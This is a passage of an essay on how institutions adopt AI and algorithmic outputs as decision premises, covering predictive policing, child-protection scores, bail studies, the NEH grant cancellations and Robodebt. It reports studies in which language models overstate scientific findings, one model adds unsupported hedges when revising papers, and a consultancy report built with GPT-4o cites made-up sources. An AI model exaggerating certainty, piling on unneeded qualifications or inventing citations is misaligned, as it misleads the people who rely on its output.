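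Hansen and Borch argue that such models create a new uncertainty as they absorb the old one. They call it critical model uncertainty, the inability to explain how and why a model arrives at its predictions. Twelve of the 45 users brought up overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its past data as if they were lasting ones. Overfitting is harder to spot if nobody can tell which patterns a model relies on. A developer at a large British hedge fund described a model that had done well in tests on ten years of data and was the best his team had ever built. Senior management refused to trade on it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from.

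On this basis, Hansen and Borch suggest that the power March and Simon saw in people who absorb uncertainty increasingly lies with machines, though they allow that better methods of explanation could shift it back. The hedge fund doesn't fit that suggestion well, because its managers rejected the model and the model's predictions never became a premise of any decision. Other interviewees similarly described traders who won't put money on what they don't understand. People may exaggerate their own caution, but this caution is plausible because a trading firm that relies on a bad model soon sees that it is losing money, whereas a children's services committee that investigates a safe family may never find out that it was wrong.

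### The Dutch police and their map

For *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, Waardenburg (2021) observed how uncertain inferences became stated facts in a Dutch police intelligence department, which she followed for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. The department worked with the Crime Anticipation System, a model that police data scientists had built to predict where and when crimes such as burglary would occur. The system divided the country into small squares and calculated a probability for each from 47 variables. It then used thresholds to convert the probabilities into coloured squares on a map, with darker colours for higher risks.

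The map was meant for local police managers, but they hardly looked at it. They left the task of reading it to intelligence officers, a low-status back-office group who until then had mostly searched databases for their colleagues. At first these officers copied every prediction into a document because they were afraid of leaving out one that might come true. Managers found the document too long and vague to use.

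The officers tried to find out why a square on the map had turned red. The data scientists showed them the list of variables but not which ones had produced a given prediction. One officer said it would help to know, "even if it's only a top three". Without that information, the officers searched police records for likely reasons. They cut the predictions they presented from an average of 28 time slots to five and from 56 locations to two, and deleted burglary predictions for places with no burglaries the week before. They also added details of their own, such as old locks, student housing and possible suspects. The system's developers had kept data about individuals out of the model to prevent profiling, but by adding suspects, the officers brought such information back in before the meeting.

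Managers liked the result. One told Waardenburg that he expected the advice to have value because people who knew the system had thought about it. March and Simon said recipients have to rely on others' judgment in much the same way. When burglaries at the station fell by 47% in a year, managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, although Waardenburg points out that crime may have fallen for other reasons.

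In the end the officers stopped relying on the system. They had a simpler Excel tool built that only showed past patterns, and they drew their own conclusions from it. At management meetings they showed a single slide with brief advice and no source, and the managers usually followed it. The managers did not know that the officers had replaced the model's predictions with their own judgement, and the head of the intelligence department wanted to spare them such details.

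A manager who said at that point that he was acting on the algorithm's predictions would have believed it, but he would have been mistaken. His premise was an officer's opinion, which people trusted partly because they trusted the system. That opinion may have been a better premise than the prediction. Waardenburg did not measure whether the officers' choices prevented more crime than the map would have, and her account covers only one department. It shows that an AI output can be dropped as information passes from one document to the next, while the people who receive the final document still believe they are using it.

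Waardenburg attributes the officers' turn away from the model to its opacity, but the model used logistic regression, not a deep neural network. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. A program could have listed the three largest contributions to each red square, though related variables would have made the list hard to interpret. The officers asked for roughly that and didn't get it. Part of the opacity was organisational, since the two groups worked in different buildings and met about twice a year.

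*Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) argues that discretion in algorithmic systems is concentrated wherever people remain uncertain about how the algorithm works. The paper draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state monopoly, where rules covered nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they gained influence out of proportion to their rank. The Dutch intelligence officers fit this pattern. They never came to understand the model, but they understood it better than the managers did, and they ended up with what one of them called "a seat at the table".

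### What language models do to a qualification

The analyst who writes the note on the Doyles, or the clerk who turns it into a committee paper, can now use a language model to do the shortening. Researchers can test whether qualifications survive by comparing the summary with the original.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. The study looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: leaving out who or how many people it applies to, changing it from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. In one case, the original reported that once-weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, alongside any treatment they were already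 receiving. The summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe option for such patients.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 drew a broad conclusion by this standard. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them and 89 of Llama 3.3's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries did so 31 times, which was not a statistically significant increase over the abstracts. Most of the models drew broad conclusions more often when told not to introduce any inaccuracies. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24.

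These counts measure changes in wording, some of which are mild. Writing that coffee "does not" raise the number of certain extra heartbeats, where the researchers wrote "did not", would mislead few people. Omitting the dose, the 26 weeks and the other treatments is more serious. Sentences with no quantity, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", can also cause misunderstanding in a committee because people interpret them differently. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) reports such differences between laypeople, scientists and language models.

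Newer models still change the certainty of what they rewrite. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models paraphrase 397 sentences of scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, or rewrite them for other audiences. Another model judged which version sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the consensus of 129 human readers more closely than the average reader's did, though the readers agreed only weakly with one another. Across the tasks, the five main models changed the certainty of 30% to 49% of sentences on average, and most of these models raised it more often than they lowered it.

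Some of their results are directly relevant to a chain like the Doyles'. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain when it paraphrased them once, and 40% after paraphrasing its own output five times. Scientific sentences changed mostly in the first paraphrase. In whole documents, which are closer to what a committee receives, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts, usually increasing it, but of only 2% to 5% of those in radiology reports. The document figures are rougher because Belem and colleagues checked only the sentence results against human readers.

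Larger models did not reliably fix the problem, and some lowered certainty more often than they raised it. When GPT-5.4 rewrote findings as news, it changed the certainty of 46% of them, raising it in 15% and lowering it in about 31%. With an explicit instruction to preserve certainty, models raised and lowered it about equally often, but they still changed the certainty of about 40% of the sentences.

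One of the latest models can be too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that the text would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs analysing results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra added 1.3 qualifications per 100 words that nothing in the paragraph supported, compared with 0.04 in the originals. It also withdrew about 8% of the original claims. Two doctoral students checked its work against the full papers and found that the withdrawals mostly corrected overstatement, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. The effect disappeared when the researchers asked only for the text to be polished.

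Liao and colleagues show how much the request matters, but they studied revision, so their results don't show that GPT-6 Astra would be cautious in a summary. A clerk who asks for a version that will stand up to criticism may get a much more guarded text than one who asks the same model to tidy the draft. The clerk gives the committee neither the file nor the request, even though the request helped determine how confident the paper sounds.

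### Whether people do the same

People have long dropped qualifications. March and Simon described the habit in 1958, so it would be wrong to blame AI for it. Research that Belem and colleagues review suggests that around 30% of scientific findings are exaggerated when the media report them. Birmingham's police reported 2,000 Dutch officers as 5,000, with no known help from software. Experts may also withhold their doubts on principle. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that some think stating uncertainty explicitly conveys more precision than they have. Decision-makers must then guess how strong the evidence is. In the Dutch case, too, people removed the source from the slide.

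The objection is right about the mechanism but less convincing about how often it happens, at least when the people are careful. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with the experts who summarise medical articles for physicians in NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'. Belem and colleagues found changed certainty in 24% of human-written news versions of the scientific sentences they studied, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' versions. They warn that the journalists had other information and aims, so the comparison is loose.

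Expert medical writers are a demanding standard. University press officers would have been easier to beat, and a council analyst writing up many cases to a tight deadline might be easier still. None of these experiments tested such an analyst, or GPT-6 Astra on the same summaries. They support the view that a good human summariser was more faithful than most of the models available in early 2025, but not a general ranking of people above machines.

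A clearer difference is that a committee can question a social worker afterwards about what she wrote. If she wrote "high risk", the chair can invite her to the meeting and ask what she saw, which facts worry her most and what would change her mind. She may remember badly or defend a view she has already committed herself to. But she can also notice that the committee is about to remove children because of a phrase she meant as grounds for a visit, and object. With a score, the committee can get such answers and objections only if somebody who understands the score is in the room.

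A language model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research from 2023 in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. Current models may do better, but the committee would still need to check their confidence figures against past results. It would also need to check a model's account of its reasons.

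However, a council can test a model in ways that no employee would tolerate. It can run the tool on 1,000 old cases whose outcomes it knows, change one fact in the Doyles' file to see whether the score moves, or have a language model summarise the same report twenty times and count how many summaries omit a caveat. March and Simon's recipient had to rely on what he happened to know of a source's biases, but a council can measure a model's biases, as long as it repeats the tests when the supplier changes the version.

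The results then have to reach the people who decide. The council can already calculate the 30% from the tool's test results and the number of families at risk. The analyst could write, "The tool flags this family. About three in ten flagged families are at risk." That is short enough to keep in a committee paper and even in the minutes, and it would prompt members to ask what else anyone knows about the Doyles.

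## Conditions under which institutions adopt AI outputs

Even if every committee paper gave the share of flagged families who are at risk, members of the Doyles' council might still ignore the flag, or act on it alone. Their response depends on the tool's accuracy, but also on how much work the committee has, who brings it the output, its rules on departing from the output, and who takes the blame if things go wrong.

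"Adoption" can mean an organisation's decision to acquire a tool, a professional's choice to consult it regularly, or reliance, the rate at which professionals replace their own first judgement with the tool's (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025, *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*). An output actually serves as a premise of a decision only when there is something close to reliance.

The study draws on interviews with 16 people in the United States: six in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. The reasons they gave for using or avoiding AI fell into four groups: their professional background, their view of the model, the consequences for themselves, and the effects on others, such as patients and employers. Journalists, lawyers and public officials used AI to search large collections of documents, but doctors seldom used similar tools to go through patients'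 histories, because they trusted their own expertise more and worried about liability. Two lawyers are too few to represent their profession, and interviews record what people think influences them, which may differ from what does. Participants in every field also said that attitudes became more favorable as people used the tools, so the balance between use and avoidance may have changed since the interviews.

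Field studies and official records point to six conditions that favour adoption, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Condition | How it favours adoption | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Too many cases to review | The output tells people where to look | Found alongside adoption |
| A form that fits existing files | Staff can use the output without translating it | Found alongside adoption |
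| A trusted presenter | Trust in the presenter replaces a check | Found alongside adoption |
| A mandate or default | Departing takes reasons, approval or proof | Official recommendations change decisions; nobody has isolated the cost of departing |
| Protection from blame | Following the output is safer than overruling it | Inferred from the effect of recommendations |
| Nobody able to check | Errors pass because no one can see them | Indirect: workers with other information departed more often from wrong scores |

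### More cases than anyone can review

The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county cannot investigate them all, and the records for a single call can contain hundreds of items. In August 2016 the county began showing its call workers a score from 1 to 20 that condenses those records into an estimate of risk.

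*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 reports from before and after the change. Workers sent an investigator in about 45% of cases in both periods, probably because the agency was already investigating as many as it had staff for. After the change, however, they investigated more of the families with the highest scores and fewer of those with low or moderate scores.

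The caseload explains why the county wanted a score but not why workers followed it, since they had handled much the same caseload without one in 2015. Overwork can even prevent adoption. Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees said that where burnout is common, people will not take on a tool that adds a step to their day.

### An output that fits the file

Staff find an output easier to use when it comes in a form they already work with. In a Colorado county, teams of about five child-protection workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports on a trial that gave these teams a score much like Allegheny's. The screen also showed the probability that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, which was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The teams seem to have discussed only the score,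 leaving out the uncertainty they had been shown, perhaps because a number out of 20 is easier to say in a meeting.

A more troubling example comes from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US agency that funds research in subjects such as history and philosophy. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, and in May 2026 the federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) also describes how two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending, chose which grants to cancel.

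NEH staff had already rated each grant "low", "medium", "high" or "not applicable" for its connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox, a DOGE official, wanted to find more grants to cancel among those marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the spreadsheet and asked each time, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and be under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

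ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry pressed American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes, and for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses. The words "at all" in the prompt encouraged such answers, and a limit of 120 characters left little room to express doubt. But the replies fit easily into a spreadsheet, and Fox combined them with the staff's ratings in lists that marked each grant "Yes" or "No" and gave a one-line "DEI Rationale". The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the lists without knowing that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales.

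None of this proves that a convenient format causes adoption. Fox chose the format because he already meant to use the answers.

### A presenter people trust

March and Simon observed that people who can't examine a claim judge it by its source. Before 2025, the NEH's chairs followed the recommendations of its advisory council more than 90% of the time. A former acting chairman testified that they did so because they trusted the peer review behind the recommendations. The process involved no machine, and the trust was probably well placed, since several layers of experts had read each application. The Dutch police managers who followed their intelligence officers' advice also relied on its source, but they were mistaken about where it came from.

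A consultancy's reputation can make text from a language model more credible. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by Deloitte of the system that penalizes jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the review. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that do not exist and attributed a made-up quotation to a court. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay part of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

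If the department was right, the invented references only made the recommendations look well supported and were never premises of them. The episode still shows a failure of checking, since a reader outside government found errors that both the firm and its client had missed. A department buys an outside review partly so that its own staff don't have to repeat the work, so they have little reason to look up the footnotes. It is harder to say whether Deloitte's reputation made the difference, because footnotes from an obscure firm might have gone unread too.

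### Recommendations and rules

The best causal evidence concerns the effect of attaching an official recommendation to a score. In Kentucky, court officers phone a judge soon after an arrest to describe the case, and the judge sets bail within minutes. In early 2011, the officers could already mention whether a points-based checklist rated the defendant's risk of reoffending or missing court as low, moderate or high. That June, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but the method of calculating risk stayed the same.

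This allowed Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Albright used about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013 to compare defendants covered by the recommendation with high-risk defendants, who were not. After the law, judges released low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail about 50% more often. Some of that rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously been free to ignore. Albright estimates that they were already using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the rest, Albright finds that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

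Judges still often departed from the recommendation. Before the law, they granted lenient bail in 32% of all cases, while the new recommendation covered 90%. Even if that 32% rose by half, to 48%, judges would still be departing from the recommendation in roughly half the cases it covered.

Virginia's courts provide similar evidence from sentencing. In the early 2000s the state added risk scores to its guidelines, which recommended that nonviolent offenders who scored below a cutoff avoid jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just above and just below the cutoff. The two groups posed almost the same risk, so a sharp difference in their sentences most likely came from the recommendation. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be sent to jail or prison, and their sentences were about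 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of all the offenders who received it.

These findings are old and concern simple scoring tools. They are good evidence that an official recommendation can change what experienced professionals do, but a language model that generates arguments for its recommendation could have more or less influence than a points total.

Overriding a recommendation was easier in Kentucky than in Allegheny County. A Kentucky judge only had to tell the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". In Allegheny County, the software labelled a case a "mandatory screen-in" when the estimated risk of a child's removal reached 18 out of 20, and a worker then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have met this threshold before the tool was introduced, and 71% of those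 that met it afterwards. Neither study isolates the effect of making overrides harder, and because Allegheny County introduced the score and the rule together, its figures can't be used to separate their effects.

The Colorado county's tool came without such a rule. Managers encouraged the teams to consult the score but left the decision to them. In a trial covering 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned which families' scores the teams could see. When a score was available, the teams wrote it down in at least 73% of cases. Yet they investigated families with high scores at about the same rate as families with low ones, much as they did when they saw no score. This suggests that Allegheny's rule mattered. But the counties differed in other ways, and the Colorado teams had to reach a unanimous decision, which may have made it harder for a score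 to change the outcome.

### When the person affected has to disprove it

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used arithmetic rather than AI, but like the British councils that ask high-scoring claimants for more evidence, it left people outside the institution to disprove a default conclusion. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the Department of Human Services divided people's yearly income from tax records by 26 to estimate their fortnightly earnings. If the estimate did not match what a person had reported while on benefits, the system automatically raised a debt. It sent notices to 526,000 people.

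Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then spends six months on benefits with no earnings and reports this correctly. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed that amount in every fortnight on benefits.

Averaging a welfare recipient's yearly income can be a reasonable ground for calling their employer, but Robodebt treated the average as proof of a debt. A lawyer quoted in LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* explained that averaging a yearly figure cannot establish a person's income in a particular fortnight. Recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, for periods going back as far as 2010. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging as the department used it did not produce accurate results.

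By the default test, the average was plainly an operative premise. In a passage quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission also faulted automation itself, calling the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. An official who handled each file might have noticed that the student's earnings stopped in June.

### Protection from blame

Albright's explanation for the Kentucky result is that the recommendation took some of the blame off judges. In a simple model, a judge setting bail considers only the criticism that could follow. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant released without money bail will reoffend or miss court, and *B* the blame the judge would then face. Let *q* be the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *J* what that costs the judge. The judge requires money when

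*p* × *B* > *q* × *J*.

With invented values of *p* = 0.2, *B* = 10, *q* = 0.5 and *J* = 3, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.5, so the judge requires money. Suppose the legislature then recommends release, which lowers *B* to 7 because the judge can point to the law if the defendant reoffends. The left side drops to 1.4, so the judge releases the defendant, even though the defendant and the prediction are the same as before.

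The same reasoning can make it risky to depart from an output. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a defendant released on low bail went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

The Kentucky data fit this account, but they do not measure blame. They show that the recommendations affected judges' decisions by more than providing information about risk. Judges might also have changed their decisions because they respected the legislature's wishes or disliked having to give a reason. In an abstract for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright describes the finding more loosely as a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which covers all three explanations.

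Stevenson and Doleac found a similar puzzle in Virginia. The state had designed its risk score for sex offenders to permit longer sentences for those at high risk, but not shorter ones for those at low risk. Sentences nevertheless fell overall. Many judges told the researchers that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may therefore have protected judges from political blame for leniency. This hypothesis would be hard to test without knowing how judges expected voters and legislators to react.

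Fear of blame can also keep institutions from adopting AI. A medical researcher told Yu and Talwalkar that a clinician with expensive malpractice insurance does not want instructions from an algorithm "unless they're going to take the liability away". Some vendors promise to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, but the lawyer remains responsible to the client. So an output protects people from blame only if others accept it as an excuse. Kentucky's judges could cite a statute. In the grants case, however, McMahon criticised the government for using AI to pick out grants and then blaming the AI, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

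### Whether anyone can check, and act on it

For a time, a software fault in Allegheny fed incorrect data into some calculations, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. The fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues, who later worked out the correct scores, a rare chance to see what professionals do with wrong ones.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled "mandatory", but only 57% of those that carried the label by mistake. The difference was larger where the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Their choices seem to have been sound, since after investigators visited, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

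These workers had listened to the call, could open the records, and had learned the job before the score was introduced. They may not have noticed any errors in the scores, since a worker who gave the caller's account more weight than the score would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. The study did not test what happens when workers lack these advantages, so it supports the last condition only indirectly. It is, however, evidence against the idea that professionals who work with a score inevitably fall into automation bias.

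Many people who face an AI output are worse placed to assess it. One of Yu and Talwalkar's legal interviewees pointed out that a defence lawyer cannot cross-examine a score. A doctor said that clinicians struggle to judge what counts as a good model when so many people are producing them.

Being able to check an AI output is not enough if the person checking it cannot change the decision. McDonald had worked in the humanities agency and could see that some of the "DEI Rationales" made no sense. On 1 April 2025 he emailed Fox that grants should continue where the rationale itself showed no connection with DEI, but he accepted that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and his colleague rejected the request. The Birmingham safety group, by contrast, could have given different advice but did not look up what had happened in Amsterdam.

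McDonald's email also casts doubt on how much ChatGPT's answers mattered. He testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate", and only about 40 of the grants made under President Biden survived. A "No" from ChatGPT apparently did little to protect a grant, although a "Yes" gave officials a reason to cancel it. The termination letter that McMahon reproduces mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT. McMahon found that the officials did use the answers, along with keyword searches and other criteria, to select grants. Even so, many of the grants would probably have been cancelled without the answers, which in those cases made the decision look more carefully reasoned than it was.

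### Professionals who set the output aside

The Virginia judges had a principled reason for ignoring many scores. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave young defendants high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac calculated that full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual rise was 4 points. Judges could accept the factual premise that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still reject the value premise that the people most likely to reoffend should be the ones in prison.

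The judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Their simulations suggest that following the scores strictly would have put fewer people in prison overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

An earlier brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) similarly concluded that the reforms in Virginia and Kentucky had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. This can be consistent with Albright's finding of a large effect in Kentucky, because Albright counted decisions not to require money rather than people in jail. Some defendants who benefited would have paid and gone home anyway, so a large change in bail decisions can produce a much smaller change in the number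 of people in jail.

A score can be useful even when staff set it aside. In the Colorado trial, children whose families' scores were available to the teams later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That estimate is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068), but a broader index of harm, built from six kinds of hospital visit, also improved and meets the threshold (*p* = 0.046). The teams carried out no more investigations than before, but they seem to have chosen them better. Their notes suggest that having a quick summary of a family's past let them pay more attention to what the caller had just reported and whether anything at home had changed. The score was useful as a lead, like the fraud score that prompted an official to reread a bank statement.

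Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The Allegheny workers appear much more skilled, but part of the difference may come from how their choices were measured. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged many of those choices against the corrected score, which is itself the algorithm's output, so workers could agree with it and still be wrong about a child.

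Institutions sometimes withdraw a system. Oregon dropped an AI tool for child-abuse cases in 2022, which Grimon and Mills cite as an example of American states holding back for fear that such tools would build in bias. Robodebt lasted much longer than it should have, given the criticism of it. It was under heavy public attack by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging. The government kept raising debts based on averages alone until November 2019. Judges in Virginia could stop using a risk score at any time without asking permission, but Robodebt's averaging was built into the system that issued the debts, so officials who doubted it could not leave it out of individual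 cases.

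## Individual belief and group acceptance

An institution can act on a claim that some of its staff doubt, as happened with Robodebt's income averaging. It can also use a claim from software in a decision before anyone has formed an opinion about the claim. Philosophers describe such cases by distinguishing between believing a claim and accepting it.

### Accepting a claim without believing it

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen set out this distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, a belief is a disposition to feel that something is true. It comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty, and people cannot acquire one just by deciding to. Acceptance is a policy of using a claim as a premise. It is voluntary and all-or-nothing, and a person who accepts a claim must also accept whatever they can see follows from it.

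Cohen asked whether a jury's verdict should state what the jurors cannot help believing or what they choose to accept. A confession that the judge has told a juror to ignore may make her feel sure that the defendant is guilty. She can still vote to acquit, because for the purposes of the trial she accepts only the evidence the court allows.

Belief comes in degrees and acceptance does not, so they can lead to different decisions from the same AI outputs. Suppose one tool gives a 70% chance that a child is at risk, another gives a 70% chance that a visit from a support worker would help, and the two are independent. The chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. But a committee that accepts any claim more likely than not will accept each claim, and must then accept the two together, even though the combination is slightly more likely to be false than true.

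Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, added that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim for one purpose and not for another. In one example, a person planning building work takes it for granted that the cost will be at the top of the estimated range, to avoid running short of money. If someone offers her a bet on the final cost, she relies on what she actually expects. Bratman saw her planning assumption as a premise suited to the decision she had to make, not as a pretence.

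The Doyles' committee could likewise accept "high risk" when it arranges a visit and reject it when it considers removing the children. But if the minutes don't record which decision the committee accepted "high risk" for, a later committee may think the earlier members believed it.

### Claims that no member believes

Suppose a three-member planning committee has to decide whether to allow new houses on Mill Lane. The county's flood map, which a machine-learning model produced, shows the lane as dry. All three members remember wading along it a few winters ago, and each privately expects it to flood again. But the committee's policy is to use the map for every application, because the map has been right more often than members' memories and because applicants deserve the same standard, so it approves the houses. The committee used "Mill Lane is outside the flood zone" as an operative premise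 of its decision, although none of its members believed it.

The policy may be sensible even though it gives a bad result here. A better one would let members put what they remember on the record and ask the county to look again.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that a group believes something when its members have openly committed themselves, together, to believing it as a body, not simply when enough of them believe it individually. She gives the example of a reading group that settles on an interpretation of a poem that perhaps no member personally holds. If a member later contradicts that interpretation without making clear that she is speaking for herself, the others have grounds to complain. By this standard, the planning committee does believe that Mill Lane is dry, and a councillor who told a reporter on the committee's behalf that it floods would be breaking a commitment.

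### The discursive dilemma

Even when everyone votes sincerely, a group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose a three-member child-protection panel will act only if two claims are true: *p*, that the child is at risk, and *q*, that intervention would help.

| Member | Accepts *p*? | Accepts *q*? | Votes to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
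| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes directly on whether to act, it decides not to, by two votes to one. If it votes on *p* and *q* separately and draws the conclusion from the results, it acts. Each member has reasoned consistently, but the majority judgements are inconsistent with one another. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the same pattern earlier in courts with several judges.

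When a conclusion depends on three conditions, a panel can adopt it even though none of its members accepts it. Suppose the third condition, *r*, is that the family would let a worker in, and that A doubts only *r*, B doubts only *q* and C doubts only *p*. Each condition wins by two votes to one, so a panel that votes on the conditions separately will act, though all three members think it should not.

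The dilemma need not be rare. If every member is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on *p* and *q*, then 6 of the 64 possible panels of three, about 9%, will split as A, B and C do. The share approaches 25% as panels grow. Members who have read the same file will usually agree more than this assumes, so these figures are only illustrative.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that a voting method will sometimes leave a group with inconsistent or incomplete judgements if it works for any consistent set of views the members might hold, gives every member equal weight and applies the same rule to every claim. To avoid this, a group has to give up one of these conditions. Many groups give up applying the same rule to every claim, and let votes on the premises settle the conclusion. This lets a panel give reasons that support its decision,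 but the panel will sometimes do what most members would have voted against.

### What control over a premise can do

Now suppose the panel takes *p* from a screening tool, and all three members treat the tool's output as settling the question.

| Tool's output on *p* | Who votes to act | Result if they vote on acting | Result if they vote on *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | No action | Action |
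| "At risk" | A and C | Action | Action |
| "Not at risk" | Nobody | No action | No action |

The output's effect depends on how the panel votes. If members vote on whether to act, "at risk" leads to an intervention that would not otherwise have happened, because C already thought it would help and now has no reason to oppose it. "Not at risk" only makes the refusal unanimous. If they vote on *p* and *q* separately, "at risk" changes nothing and "not at risk" stops an intervention. The counterfactual test would therefore give different results for the same output and the same three people, depending on a voting procedure that has nothing to do with AI.

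Once *p* is settled, there is no dilemma, because each member's vote on whether to act depends only on the tool's output and *q*. This makes the panel's work easier and its minutes tidier, but it does so by excluding C's doubts about *p* from the vote. If C had those doubts because he had met the family, the panel has discarded some of its best evidence.

Control over *p* gives only partial control over the decision. Because the panel needs both claims to act, "not at risk" prevents action, while "at risk" leaves the decision to the majority on *q*. If A came to doubt that intervention would help, the panel would not act, whatever the tool's output. If either claim were enough, "at risk" would guarantee action, and "not at risk" would leave the decision to the majority on *q*. So a council that wants to know how much influence it is giving a supplier has to look at its own decision rule as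 well as the tool.

### Lackey's objection

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that accounts like Gilbert's make it too easy for a group to choose what it believes. Suppose the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris know that smoking is harmful but jointly accept that it is safe, and the company tells the public it is safe. Lying means asserting something you believe is false. If joint acceptance were enough for belief, the company would believe its own statement and would not be lying. A review of her book *The Epistemology of Groups* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this argument compelling and adds that Lackey also uses it against premise-based accounts.

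*Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) paraphrases such an account in terms of a group's "operative members", roughly those whose views count towards its decisions. On this account, the group believes a claim if and only if (1) it is common knowledge among these members that the claim is true exactly when certain premises are true, (2) each of them believes the claim exactly when she believes all the premises, and (3) for each premise, a majority of them believes it. By this standard, the panel of A, B and C believes that the child is at risk and that intervention would help, though only A believes both.

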